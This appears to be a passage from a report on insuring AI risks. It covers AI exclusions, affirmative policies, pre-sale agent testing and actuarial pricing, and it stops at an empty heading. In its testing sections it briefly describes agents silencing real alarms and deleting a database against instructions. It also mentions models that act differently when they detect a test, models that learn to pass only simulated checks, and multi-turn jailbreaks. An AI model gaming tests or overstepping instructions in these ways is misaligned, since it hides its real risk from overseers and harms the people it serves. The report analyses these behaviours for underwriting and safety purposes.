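A business with general liability insurance usually expects it to pay for injuries and property damage, whatever caused them. Insurers wrote most of these policies before companies used AI widely, so the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk insurers carry falls under silent cover of this kind. Insurers never priced this risk, so the cold store in the earlier example would pay the same premium whether or not its refrigeration agent could switch off the alarms.

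### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). An article in the National Law Review explains what each one removes from a general liability policy. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

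CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that is often broader than businesspeople expect, according to a second National Law Review article. AI need not be the only cause. If the cold store's agent ran on a language model, its insurer could refuse the bakery's claim even though a worn valve had contributed to the leak. W.R. Berkley, another insurer, has proposed broader wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It might then refuse a claim just because the plaintiff's lawyer had blamed AI.

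In April 2026 The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Neither figure measures how many policies now contain one, because insurers do not have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion and that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

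Brokers acting for buyers are resisting AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage of Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, he said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed an exclusion. Marsh acts for buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it is large enough to move a lot of business to other insurers. The exclusions could remain rare if enough insurers compete for that business.

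CSIS treats the exclusions as a threat to AI adoption. But they may encourage more safety spending than silent cover, which, like a flat premium, costs the same however careful the policyholder is. A cold store without cover for its agent would be liable for the bakery's whole $8 million claim, so it would have more reason to put the alarm on a separate circuit or stop using the agent. However, if the cold store had only $1 million in assets, most of the bakery's claim could go unpaid.

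The gap in cover is also smaller than one widely repeated count implies. In a table inspired by Aon's work, CSIS finds that 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type are excluded. But many of those combinations were never likely to be covered. For example, insurance against employees' discrimination claims is not expected to pay for patent infringement. Aon's original analysis also dates from 2023.

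### Policies that name AI

Several insurers and specialist agencies now sell affirmative cover. Most of their customers are deployers or smaller vendors.

| Seller | Intended buyers | What the policy covers | Reported top limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI vendors and businesses that use AI | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed standard | $50 million |
| AIUC | Companies that sell or use AI agents | Losses caused by agents | $50 million |
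| Armilla | Companies exposed to failures of AI models | Legal costs and damages from errors, invented facts and regulatory breaches | $25 million |
| Testudo | Medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits over that use | Not reported |
| AXA XL | Companies that build or run their own generative models | Tampered training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act, as an addition to cyber cover | Not reported |
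| Cowbell | Small and medium American businesses that use agents | Agents that exceed their authority, leak data or produce unsafe results | Not reported; on sale from January 2027 |

CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Cowbell's policy covers a business's own losses and claims against it, including claims for bodily injury, according to a National Law Review article.

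Munich Re's policy, sold since 2018, gives the vendor the most direct reason to improve its model. The insurer's experts examine the model and agree with the customer on an acceptable error rate. Suppose a lender buys a tool for screening mortgage applications, and the agreed rate is 3 per cent. If the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the policy pays for the resulting loss, and the lender doesn't have to sue. Munich Re bases the price on the measured error rate, so a more accurate tool costs less to insure. This works for mistakes that are common enough to count, but the frontier-model accidents that worry people most are too rare for that.

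AXA XL's cover generally does not extend to businesses that use another company's model, such as ChatGPT. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at AI model suppliers, at least for now, because one such failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once. This exclusion helps protect insurers' solvency, but it weakens the link between deployers' insurance and developers' behaviour. If the cold store's insurer will not pay when the underlying model fails, it has little reason to charge the cold store less for using a safer model.

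### Why the limits are low

A $50 million limit is small for a company the size of OpenAI. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, examined why insurers are reluctant to offer more. It rated the risks of generative AI against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The criteria include whether losses occur at random, how often they occur, and whether the law permits insurance against them.

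In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) say three problems stand out. The largest possible loss is too big, the average loss is high, and the policyholder knows much more than the insurer about how it uses AI. The Geneva Association calls the ratings inherently subjective and says others might set the boundaries between them differently.

The average loss is hard to estimate. CSIS cites a chatbot's mistake that cost Air Canada C$812 and a copyright settlement that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, and presents both as results of the same kind of failure. This exaggerates the problem, because an insurer could price the two separately. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic's case was about how it had obtained books.

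An insurer can do little about the largest possible loss except cap its payout, but it can test the customer's system to learn more about it.

### What AIUC tests before it sells

AIUC, whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, built its business around AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. An outside auditor checks a company's controls and documents, and testers try to make the agent ignore its instructions, invent facts, produce harmful answers or misuse the software it can operate. A certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter because agents change often.

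Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, describe how an insurer can use results like these. The insurer asks about the agent's safeguards and how well the company's staff understand AI. It runs or requires performance tests, and may break part of the surrounding system to see how the agent responds. It then uses the scores to help set the premium.

A tester might run the refrigeration agent through 1,000 simulated nights on which the pressure alarm goes off. If the agent silenced a real alarm on three of them, the insurer could refuse cover until the vendor made the agent ask a human before silencing an alarm. The change would cost little, and a small vendor that needs the policy to win a contract would probably make it.

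The tests put less pressure on the developer of the underlying model than on the vendor of the agent. They cover the finished agent, and the vendor can often pass by adding a filter, removing a permission or switching suppliers. These fixes don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to train a model differently or postpone a release. AIUC also has a commercial reason to keep its certificates within reach of enough customers, although frequent claims would eventually make insurers less willing to back its policies.

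### Cover for OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier developers buy ordinary corporate insurance, and the reported amounts for AI risks are modest. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that Aon had arranged cover of up to $300 million for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (capital that insurers are willing to put at risk) for companies that provide models.

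George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed. He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing demand as strong, but his account of the shortage matches Aon's.

Insurers might not pay after the worst accidents, even if an AI company has $300 million of cover. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, the insurer could probably refuse the claim.

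Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded the available insurance, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. The settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover and equal to nine months of Anthropic's revenue at the mid-2025 rate Trout gave, about $2 billion a year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). At that rate, the same settlement would equal less than nine days' revenue.

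OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which would probably put little outside pressure on them.

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other frontier developers have similar terms. The exception is copyright claims, which several developers promise to cover. The bakery never signed the cold store's contract with the developer, so the cap wouldn't stop it from suing the developer. But if the bakery sued only the cold store and won $8 million, and the cold store had paid the developer $50,000 in fees over those 12 months, the cold store could recover at most $50,000 from the developer. The developer would then have little financial reason to prevent another leak.

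### What a discount is worth to a frontier developer

Trout puts the yearly price of technology liability cover at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy limit, or $0.9 million to $9 million for a $300 million limit. His rough average for all American property and casualty insurance is near the top of that range, at 2 to 3 per cent. AI cover might cost more because the risk is new, so the table also includes a hypothetical rate of 10 per cent.

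The table uses $70 billion for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, but that figure is uncertain. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and a report in August had put the figure at just over $40 billion.

| Price as a share of the limit | Yearly premium for $300 million | Time OpenAI needs to earn it | Value of a 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
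| 0.3% | $0.9 million | 7 minutes | $180,000 |
| 3% | $9 million | 68 minutes | $1.8 million |
| 10% (hypothetical) | $30 million | 3 hours 45 minutes | $6 million |

With revenue of $40 billion, earning the $9 million premium would take about two hours.

A discount of $1.8 million might pay for an outside test or better logs, but it could hardly influence a release date. If a new model would add a tenth to OpenAI's revenue, each week of delay would cost about $135 million in sales. For a 20 per cent discount to offset one week's delay, the premium would have to be about $670 million. If the premium were 3 per cent of the policy's limit, that limit would be more than $22 billion. Trout puts the most that any company can insure commercially at less than $20 billion.

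The same percentages matter more to a small vendor. A $5 million policy at 3 per cent costs $150,000 a year, and a $30,000 discount could pay for a round of testing that the vendor would otherwise skip.

An insurer could affect a frontier developer more by refusing cover than by raising the premium, because some corporate customers insist on proof of insurance. If only 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue depended on that proof, losing it would cost the company $700 million a year, almost 80 times the $9 million premium. An insurer could therefore get a developer to run a particular test, even one costing millions, by making it a condition of cover. Insurance also helps to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk, and that reassurance may be worth more to a company preparing to go public.

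Nobody seems to have measured how much revenue depends on insurance, and 1 per cent may be too high. CSIS reports that large businesses already accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier developers. A bank that accepts a 12-month cap on liability might also accept a supplier that insures itself through a captive. If one insurer's conditions were too demanding, OpenAI could go without $300 million of cover far more easily than a small vendor could go without $5 million.

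There appears to be no documented case of an insurer making a frontier developer change how it trains, tests or releases a model. Two smaller cases come closest: the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs is a named AIUC customer, and underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask applicants structured questions about how they manage AI. But a list of requirements doesn't show what a company was doing before it applied. A useful case study would compare the same product's safeguards before and after the insurer's demand, and explain why the company would not have made the change anyway.

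### Could a $20 billion loss bankrupt a frontier developer?

Insurance has a larger problem to correct when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Trout considered a $20 billion loss because insurers could conceivably cover most of it. In mid-2025 he thought it extremely unlikely that such a loss would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups were more vulnerable. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, but much of that value was in ideas and staff, which a court could not easily sell.

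Those figures are out of date. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. A $20 billion loss would be less than a third of the money raised and about 2 per cent of the valuation. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026).

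Anthropic's $965 billion valuation isn't cash, and the company may already have promised much of its new money to data centres. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reported in June that the company had submitted its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders could not easily check this. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, treated the valuation as a price that the company still had to justify in its prospectus. A disaster would also reduce the valuation just when the company needed to raise money.

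Still, Anthropic could sell new shares to pay its victims as long as investors thought the business was worth more than it owed. A $20 billion loss would make that impossible only if the accident wiped out about 98 per cent of the company's value, which could happen if governments banned its models but seems unlikely. A $100 billion loss is more dangerous because a 90 per cent fall in value would be enough.

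The bankruptcy argument for insuring frontier developers is therefore weaker than it was in 2025. The losses that could still ruin Anthropic or OpenAI are mostly larger than commercial insurers could cover. The argument remains strong for smaller developers. Trout put yearly revenue at about $30 million for Mistral and about $100 million for Cohere, and even if both have grown rapidly since then, they could not pay $20 billion.

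### What buyers and underwriters told surveys

The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 insurance buyers in February 2025, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents had to understand roughly what generative AI was, have some control over insurance decisions, and work for an organisation that used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. The vast majority bought insurance for businesses using AI, so the results provide little information about frontier developers.

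More than 90 per cent of respondents to a Geneva Association survey said they would value insurance for generative AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would be willing to pay at least 10 per cent on top of their current insurance costs for it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the smallest firms did. The Geneva Association calls the overall figure surprisingly high and advises caution.

That advice is sound, because the survey question didn't describe a policy's limit, its exclusions or what the insurer would require, and respondents who said they would pay more weren't committing to do so. The survey offers no evidence that they would accept an inspection or install a safeguard in return for cover. More than 60 per cent of medium and large firms also believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some may be right, because a policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover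 it (known as silent cover), but their insurers may add an exclusion at the next renewal.

Demand for insurance was higher among firms that used AI often or had already suffered a severe failure. This is consistent with adverse selection, but a firm that has had a severe failure may also have become more careful, and the survey data can't show which explanation is right.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94 per cent of them from underwriters. Members could choose among 65 imagined losses, such as an accountant giving a client bad tax advice because of an AI error. Only four of the 65 received enough responses to report, with between 6 and 19 each.

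Across all the responses, 45 per cent rated customers' risk management good enough to make the risk acceptable in most cases, 37 per cent rated it good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18 per cent rated it inadequate. For bad professional advice, 89 per cent thought it adequate, but the percentages for that scenario suggest a group of 19 people, so 89 per cent would be 17 of them.

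Trout and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that underwriters are complacent. They point out that nearly 50 per cent of respondents think customers manage AI adequately, while only one business in five in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is weak, because a firm can adequately manage an AI tool for drafting letters without any system for governing agents.

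Many underwriters found the survey difficult because they often didn't know whether a customer used AI, and insurers collected little information about it when selling a policy. The association says most answers rested on opinion rather than data. An underwriter who doesn't know that a cold store uses an AI agent can't ask for safeguards such as a separate alarm circuit.

### Directors' own cover

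Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives when shareholders or others sue them over their decisions. Without it, a $10 million judgment might ruin a director if the company could not or would not pay. Even a premium equal to an hour of OpenAI's revenue could therefore matter to the people who run the company if their own coverage were at risk.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested using directors' fear of losing their own money to strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. He wrote on social media that if somebody reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors cover. A director who had ignored the warning would then have to worry about personal losses.

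The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because directors' policies normally cover claims of poor oversight, and their misconduct exclusions usually require proof of fraud or other deliberate wrongdoing. An insurer would probably need a more specific reason to refuse a claim, such as the company's failure to disclose the report when it renewed the policy. Sacks described a possibility, and no insurer appears to have denied cover to a frontier developer's directors on this basis.

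Broad AI exclusions would also undermine the idea of using directors' insurance to encourage action on safety reports. Berkley designed its exclusion partly for directors' policies. If such a policy excludes every claim involving AI, a director who acted on every safety report has no more cover than one who ignored them all. Where AI claims are still covered, directors would have one more reason to discourage written reports.

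## How to price a risk that keeps changing

An underwriter who knew every safeguard around a cold store's refrigeration agent would still have to work out a premium. In most kinds of insurance, pricing starts with past claims. If 10,000 similar businesses made 200 claims last year, each has roughly a 2 per cent chance of making one next year. Actuaries, the statisticians who work out insurers' prices, have long had rules for how far to trust such a figure. Those rules work less well when the insured technology changes every few months.

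### How many claims are enough

Chance alone makes the number of claims vary from year to year. If an insurer expects λ claims on average and they occur independently, the actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) is √λ. An insurer that expects 100 claims is typically off by about 10, or 10 per cent, while one that expects 10,000 is off by about 100, or 1 per cent.

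A common standard is that the count should fall within 5 per cent of the true average 90 per cent of the time. For large λ, the Poisson distribution is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 90 per cent of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The insurer therefore needs

1.645 · √λ ≤ 0.05 · λ

Rearranging gives √λ ≥ 1.645/0.05 = 32.9, and squaring gives λ ≥ 1,082. This number is well known among actuaries, and a Society of Actuaries report has a section on where it comes from.

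Estimating the total cost of claims takes more data, because claims also differ in size. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives the adjustment, which multiplies 1,082 by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by the average claim. If c is 1, the insurer needs about 2,165 claims. If a few enormous claims raise c to 3, it needs more than 10,800.

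An insurer with fewer claims can still use them, but it blends them with a broader average:

estimate = Z · own record + (1 − Z) · group average

Under the classical rule, Z is the square root of the ratio of claims observed to claims required. With 100 claims, Z is √(100/1,082), or about 30 per cent.

According to *Credibility*, a chapter in an online insurance textbook, Whitney wrote in 1918 that fairness required weighing a policyholder's own experience against everyone else's, but there was no satisfactory method for doing this until Bühlmann's papers of 1967 and 1969. In Bühlmann's formula, the weight given to a firm's own record is Z = n/(n + K), where n is the number of years on record. K is the variance caused by luck within a typical firm's record, divided by the variance between firms' true averages. The more firms' true averages differ, the smaller K is, and the fewer years it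 takes for a firm's own record to get a large weight.

Suppose the average cold store has two claims a year. The variance from luck is 2, and the variance between stores' true averages is 0.5, so K is 4. A store with four claims in its first year has a Z of 1/5, and the insurer expects 2.4 claims from it next year. If it averages four claims a year over four years, Z rises to 1/2 and the estimate rises to 3.

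The same weight limits how much a premium based on past claims can reward safety. If the store spends on prevention and has two fewer claims in its first year, the insurer's estimate for the next year falls by only 0.4 of a claim. A careful store has to wait years for the full discount, and by then it may be running a different agent.

### When old claims go out of date

The classical method dates from Mowbray's 1914 paper on workers' compensation insurance. The method assumes an average that stays the same over time, as O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* explains.

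Actuaries have known for decades that this assumption often fails. In *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, Mahler (1990) tested credibility methods on the win-loss records of baseball teams, whose quality changes over time, as an insured firm's might. He concluded that when risks shift, older years deserve much less weight, and adding more of them may barely improve the estimate. In *The Credibility of the Overall Rate Indication*, Boor uses formulas for a risk that drifts with both a trend and random movements. These methods can't make up for a shortage of recent claims.

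A hypothetical example shows how severe the limit could be for AI. An insurer receives λ = 100 claims a year, and the evidence in each claim loses half its value every four months. A claim t years old then has weight e^(−at), where a = ln 2 ÷ (1/3), or about 2.08.

Added up over an endless past, the weights have an expected total of λ/a, or about 48. The variance of that total is λ/(2a), or about 24, because calculating a variance involves squaring each weight. The standard deviation is therefore 4.9, which is 10.2 per cent of 48. An ordinary count would be that precise if it contained

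(λ/a)² ÷ (λ/(2a)) = 2λ/a ≈ 96 claims

The effective number of claims never rises above 96, so the margin of error at 90 per cent confidence is at least 1.645/√96, or about 17 per cent.

| Years of data | Claims, if old data stay valid | Margin of error | Effective claims, if value halves every four months | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5% | 75 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 11.6% | 93 | 17.0% |
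| 5 | 500 | 7.4% | 96 | 16.8% |
| 11 | 1,100 | 5.0% | 96 | 16.8% |

After two years, waiting achieves almost nothing. To get within 5 per cent, the insurer would need about 1,125 claims every year.

A 17 per cent margin is tolerable, since an insurer can add a cushion to the price. A trend is harder to handle. Suppose the claim rate also doubles every year. The growth rate is then g = ln 2, and the weighted average is a/(a + g), or three-quarters, of the current rate. Having more claims does not correct this 25 per cent underestimate.

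The premium also has to cover the year ahead. If the rate keeps rising, it will average 1.44 times today's rate over that year, and a premium based on the estimate would pay for only about 52 per cent of the expected claims. The insurer could correct for this if it knew the rise would continue, but if the rate then stopped growing, the corrected price would be about 44 per cent too high.

Giving old claims even less weight reduces this bias but increases the noise. With a half-life of one month, the estimate is 8 per cent too low, but the effective number of claims drops to 24 and the margin of error for a steady rate doubles to 34 per cent.

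The four-month half-life is an assumption, chosen to match the pace at which agents are improving. Nobody has measured how quickly AI claims data lose their value. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months, and argue that claims tables will therefore always lag behind. But harm does not necessarily double when task length does. An agent that can work alone for eight hours instead of four may be no more likely to silence a pressure alarm, and the cold store may still give it the same short task.

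The direction of the trend also depends on what the insurer counts. Total incidents have been rising, but in Trout and colleagues' index, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent in two years. If that figure were accurate and the decline continued, the same weighted average would overestimate the risk per use by about 64 per cent. When insurers overcharge, careful customers are the most likely to go without cover.

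### Pricing from tests of the current system

Trout and colleagues want insurers to fill the gap with tests, which they call quasi-actuarial data. Their formula multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk of many claims at once, and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

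Insurers can estimate the cost of a failure partly from older claims that had nothing to do with AI, since bad financial advice costs about the same whether a person or an AI gives it. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, helps show how bad the worst cases could be. Insurers can estimate the probability of failure by running the system in realistic conditions and counting its failures. To measure how much the system is used, Trout and colleagues suggest a feed of usage data from the model's developer, similar to the data some car insurers collect from devices that record driving.

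In the earlier example, testers ran the refrigeration agent through 1,000 simulated nights, and it silenced a real alarm on three of them. Suppose a cold store has two real alarms a year, one silenced alarm in ten leads to a leak, and a leak costs $2 million. The expected loss is 0.003 × 2 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $1,200 a year. If the adjustments raise that by half and the insurer's margin is 20 per cent of the premium, the premium is $2,250. A vendor that insures 500 of these stores and halves the failure rate would save about $560,000 a year, and could get the discount as soon as the new version passed the tests.

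Three failures are too few to set a precise price, because the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 7.8 per 1,000 nights. To estimate the rate to within 5 per cent, the testers would need 1,082 failures, or about 361,000 nights. Running that many nights is impossible in a real cold store but may be feasible in a simulator, which is the main attraction of the method.

Tests can also distinguish between customers that a claims table would group together. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards.

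Insurers already price some risks from inspections. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office scores towns' fire protection out of 105.5, based on factors such as equipment, training and water supply, and property insurers charge less in towns with better scores. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers could inspect the same reactor for decades. Trout and colleagues also estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about 50 years for a nuclear plant and about eight months for an AI agent.

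### Pricing from an agent's logs

A more detailed proposal, from *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is to price each combination of customer, task and trace (the record of what an agent did). Xu, Dai and colleagues argue that an insurer can't set a price based on the model alone, because the same mistake might cost nothing in a test environment and a great deal at a bank.

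Their software scores every action in a trace on five features: how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly it can be attributed to the agent. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an agent that only reads files scores zero. The overall score combines the average action with the riskiest ones, and a simple curve converts it into a probability of loss, p. The expected claim is then

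p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v is the strength of the evidence that the agent caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. Suppose p is 2 per cent, v is 0.8 and ρ is 10 per cent. For a $200,000 loss with a $20,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, the insurer would pay at most $100,000. The expected claim is $1,440.

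Xu and colleagues tested pricing from traces on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, and pricing from traces reduced it to $569. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, subsidising riskier ones.

These error figures are weak evidence about real insurance because they aren't based on any insurer's claims. Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that set the losses, and the pricing method used much of the same information as those rules. They acknowledge that the results aren't usable as actual rates. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the loss amounts. The score's performance on 5,000 real coding traces is more informative. It would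 rank a randomly chosen bad run as riskier than a randomly chosen good one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The paper's finding about prevention is probably more useful for safety. Better pricing did not change the size of the worst losses. They fell only when the system used the score to stop an agent and call for a review, which it did when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. On the real traces, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, although this figure also depends on the same invented loss rules. The system called for a review in 19 per cent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed reviews in 51 per cent to give the same protection.

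Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a fixed job and restricted permissions, so that past traces are comparable with future ones. The method suits the refrigeration agent but not a frontier developer's general-purpose model, and they say it can't price open-ended exploration or systems that improve themselves.

### Why a good test score might mislead

A simulator can precisely measure an agent's simulated behavior. If real sensors corrode in ways that the simulated ones don't, and corrosion causes half of the real failures, then 361,000 nights of testing will produce a precise estimate that is half the true failure rate. Long conversations cause a similar problem for chatbots. Trout and colleagues note that a model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply by the tenth attempt, so a single-question test would miss the failure.

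Insurers could check their tests against later claims, which takes fewer claims than setting a price from scratch. Suppose an insurer divides its customers into two equal groups by test score and receives 100 claims. If 67 come from the group with worse scores, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer still couldn't set either group's price to within 5 per cent, but it would have good reason to offer the group with better scores a discount. It would need to repeat the check as models changed.

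A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A capable model could recognise a test without anyone having planned it, for example if every simulated alarm sounded exactly on the hour. If the agent silenced 0.3 per cent of alarms in tests but 3 per cent in use, a premium based on the tests would be a tenth of what it should be. Traces from real use are less prone to this problem because the agent is doing its ordinary job, but the insurer gets them only after taking on the risk.

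Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test. This is partly what the insurer wants, since an agent trained never to silence alarms is safer. But the agent might learn to handle only the alarms in the simulator. Developers have a reason to spend money on whatever lowers their premium, so a bad test could divert safety spending from something more useful. Changing the test often and keeping its questions secret would help, but it would also make it harder for developers to know what to fix, and Trout and colleagues want standards to give developers clear guidance.

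None of this gives a probability for the largest accidents. Testers can't run a frontier model through thousands of simulated years and count the catastrophes, because nobody knows how to simulate the rest of the world well enough.

### A thousand policies and one model

All these calculations treat claims as independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to businesses whose agents run on the same model, and each policy has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year and will rarely see 20.

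Now suppose that half of each business's risk comes from a flaw in the model. Each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the flaw appears and every policyholder claims at once. In years when it doesn't appear, each policyholder has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of claiming. The average cost is almost the same as before.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
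| Average claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a typical year | $10 million | $5 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation per policy, 1,000 policies | $3,100 | $70,000 |
| Standard deviation per policy, 100,000 policies | $310 | $70,000 |

The last row shows why insurers fear accumulation risk. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results more predictable, but here it only increases the loss when a shared failure happens. In a formula given by Xu and colleagues, the variance of the average claim falls towards a limit above zero as the number of policies grows. That limit is q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the average claim in a year with a shared failure and the average claim in an ordinary year, where q is the chance of the shared failure.

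The insurer could also look successful for a long time. In 199 years out of 200 it would pay out about $5 million, and competitors might conclude that $10 million in premiums was too much. They couldn't learn otherwise from claims records until the flaw appeared.

A real flaw would probably affect fewer than all 1,000 customers. Trout and colleagues point out that developers fix many flaws quickly and that most businesses keep a second supplier's model in reserve. But customers also share cloud companies, and one court ruling that widened liability could lead to claims against many of them at once. Agents from different businesses might also react to one another and cause failures, as trading programs have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Trout and colleagues expect that at most 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.

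Insurers currently use exclusions and low policy limits to handle accumulation, the risk that one fault in a widely used model leads to many claims at once. If they charged for it instead, the model with the most customers would carry the largest surcharge, even if it were the safest one available. A business might then save money by switching to a less safe model that fewer others used.

### What storm models have

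Hurricanes also cause thousands of claims at once, and insurers price that risk without waiting for a long record of hurricane losses. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 bankrupted several insurers in Florida, the industry came to rely on catastrophe models. A typical model uses weather records and physics to simulate thousands of years of storms. It places each storm over a map of insured buildings, uses engineering data to estimate the damage at a given wind speed, and applies the terms of each policy. Insurers can then estimate, for instance, the loss they should expect to exceed once in 250 years.

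Trout and colleagues want risk modelling firms to build an AI equivalent of their catastrophe models, with defined events and estimated losses. Nearly every part of it is missing. There is no long record from which to generate events, and no physical law limits what a new AI model can do. Information about who is exposed is also incomplete, because nobody systematically tracks which businesses depend on which AI models, cloud companies and tools. There is no curve for converting a given flaw into dollars of damage. Unlike a storm, a criminal using AI might also seek out the most vulnerable targets.

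The easiest gap for insurers to fix is not knowing which customers use which model. They could ask each customer and add up the answers, which would at least show how much they could lose if one model failed. Scenarios can help with the other gaps, provided that everyone treats the probabilities in them as assumptions rather than measurements.

### Lessons that outlast a model

An insurer with a storm model can simulate how past hurricanes would damage today's buildings. Testers can similarly recreate a past AI incident and put a current model in it. If an agent once deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, testers can give later models the same instruction and a copy of the database. The scenario remains useful even after the original failure rate is out of date. An incident database can therefore support this kind of testing even if it doesn't record every incident,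 as long as its reports have enough detail to recreate what happened.

The cost of harm also changes slowly. Ammonia injures people in the same way whichever AI model runs the refrigeration, so an insurer can use decades of claims from ordinary leaks to estimate that cost.

Some lessons concern an agent's permissions, and these can stay useful after the agent is updated. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that reads strangers' emails and customer records but can't send anything out has no way to leak the records, however cleverly an email is worded. Backups that the agent can't delete offer similar protection. But a filter that blocks one known trick, or a measured error rate, may be worthless after the next update.

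An insurer that sorted its claims this way could learn much more from them. Suppose the predictive value of claims caused by excessive permissions has a half-life of three years instead of four months, and the underlying rate of these claims is stable. With 100 of them a year, the effective number rises from 96 to about 866, and the margin of error falls from 17 per cent to under 6 per cent.

Most of these durable precautions are the responsibility of the deployer or the agent's vendor, so old incidents are much less useful for pricing the risk from how a frontier developer trains and tests its models.

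## Proposals to strengthen the incentives

Frontier developers can go without insurance if they dislike an insurer's terms, and they can often keep an incident private if they fear publicity. Several proposals would remove one or both of these options. Almost none have been implemented, so the case for them rests on theory and on experience in other industries.

### Compulsory insurance

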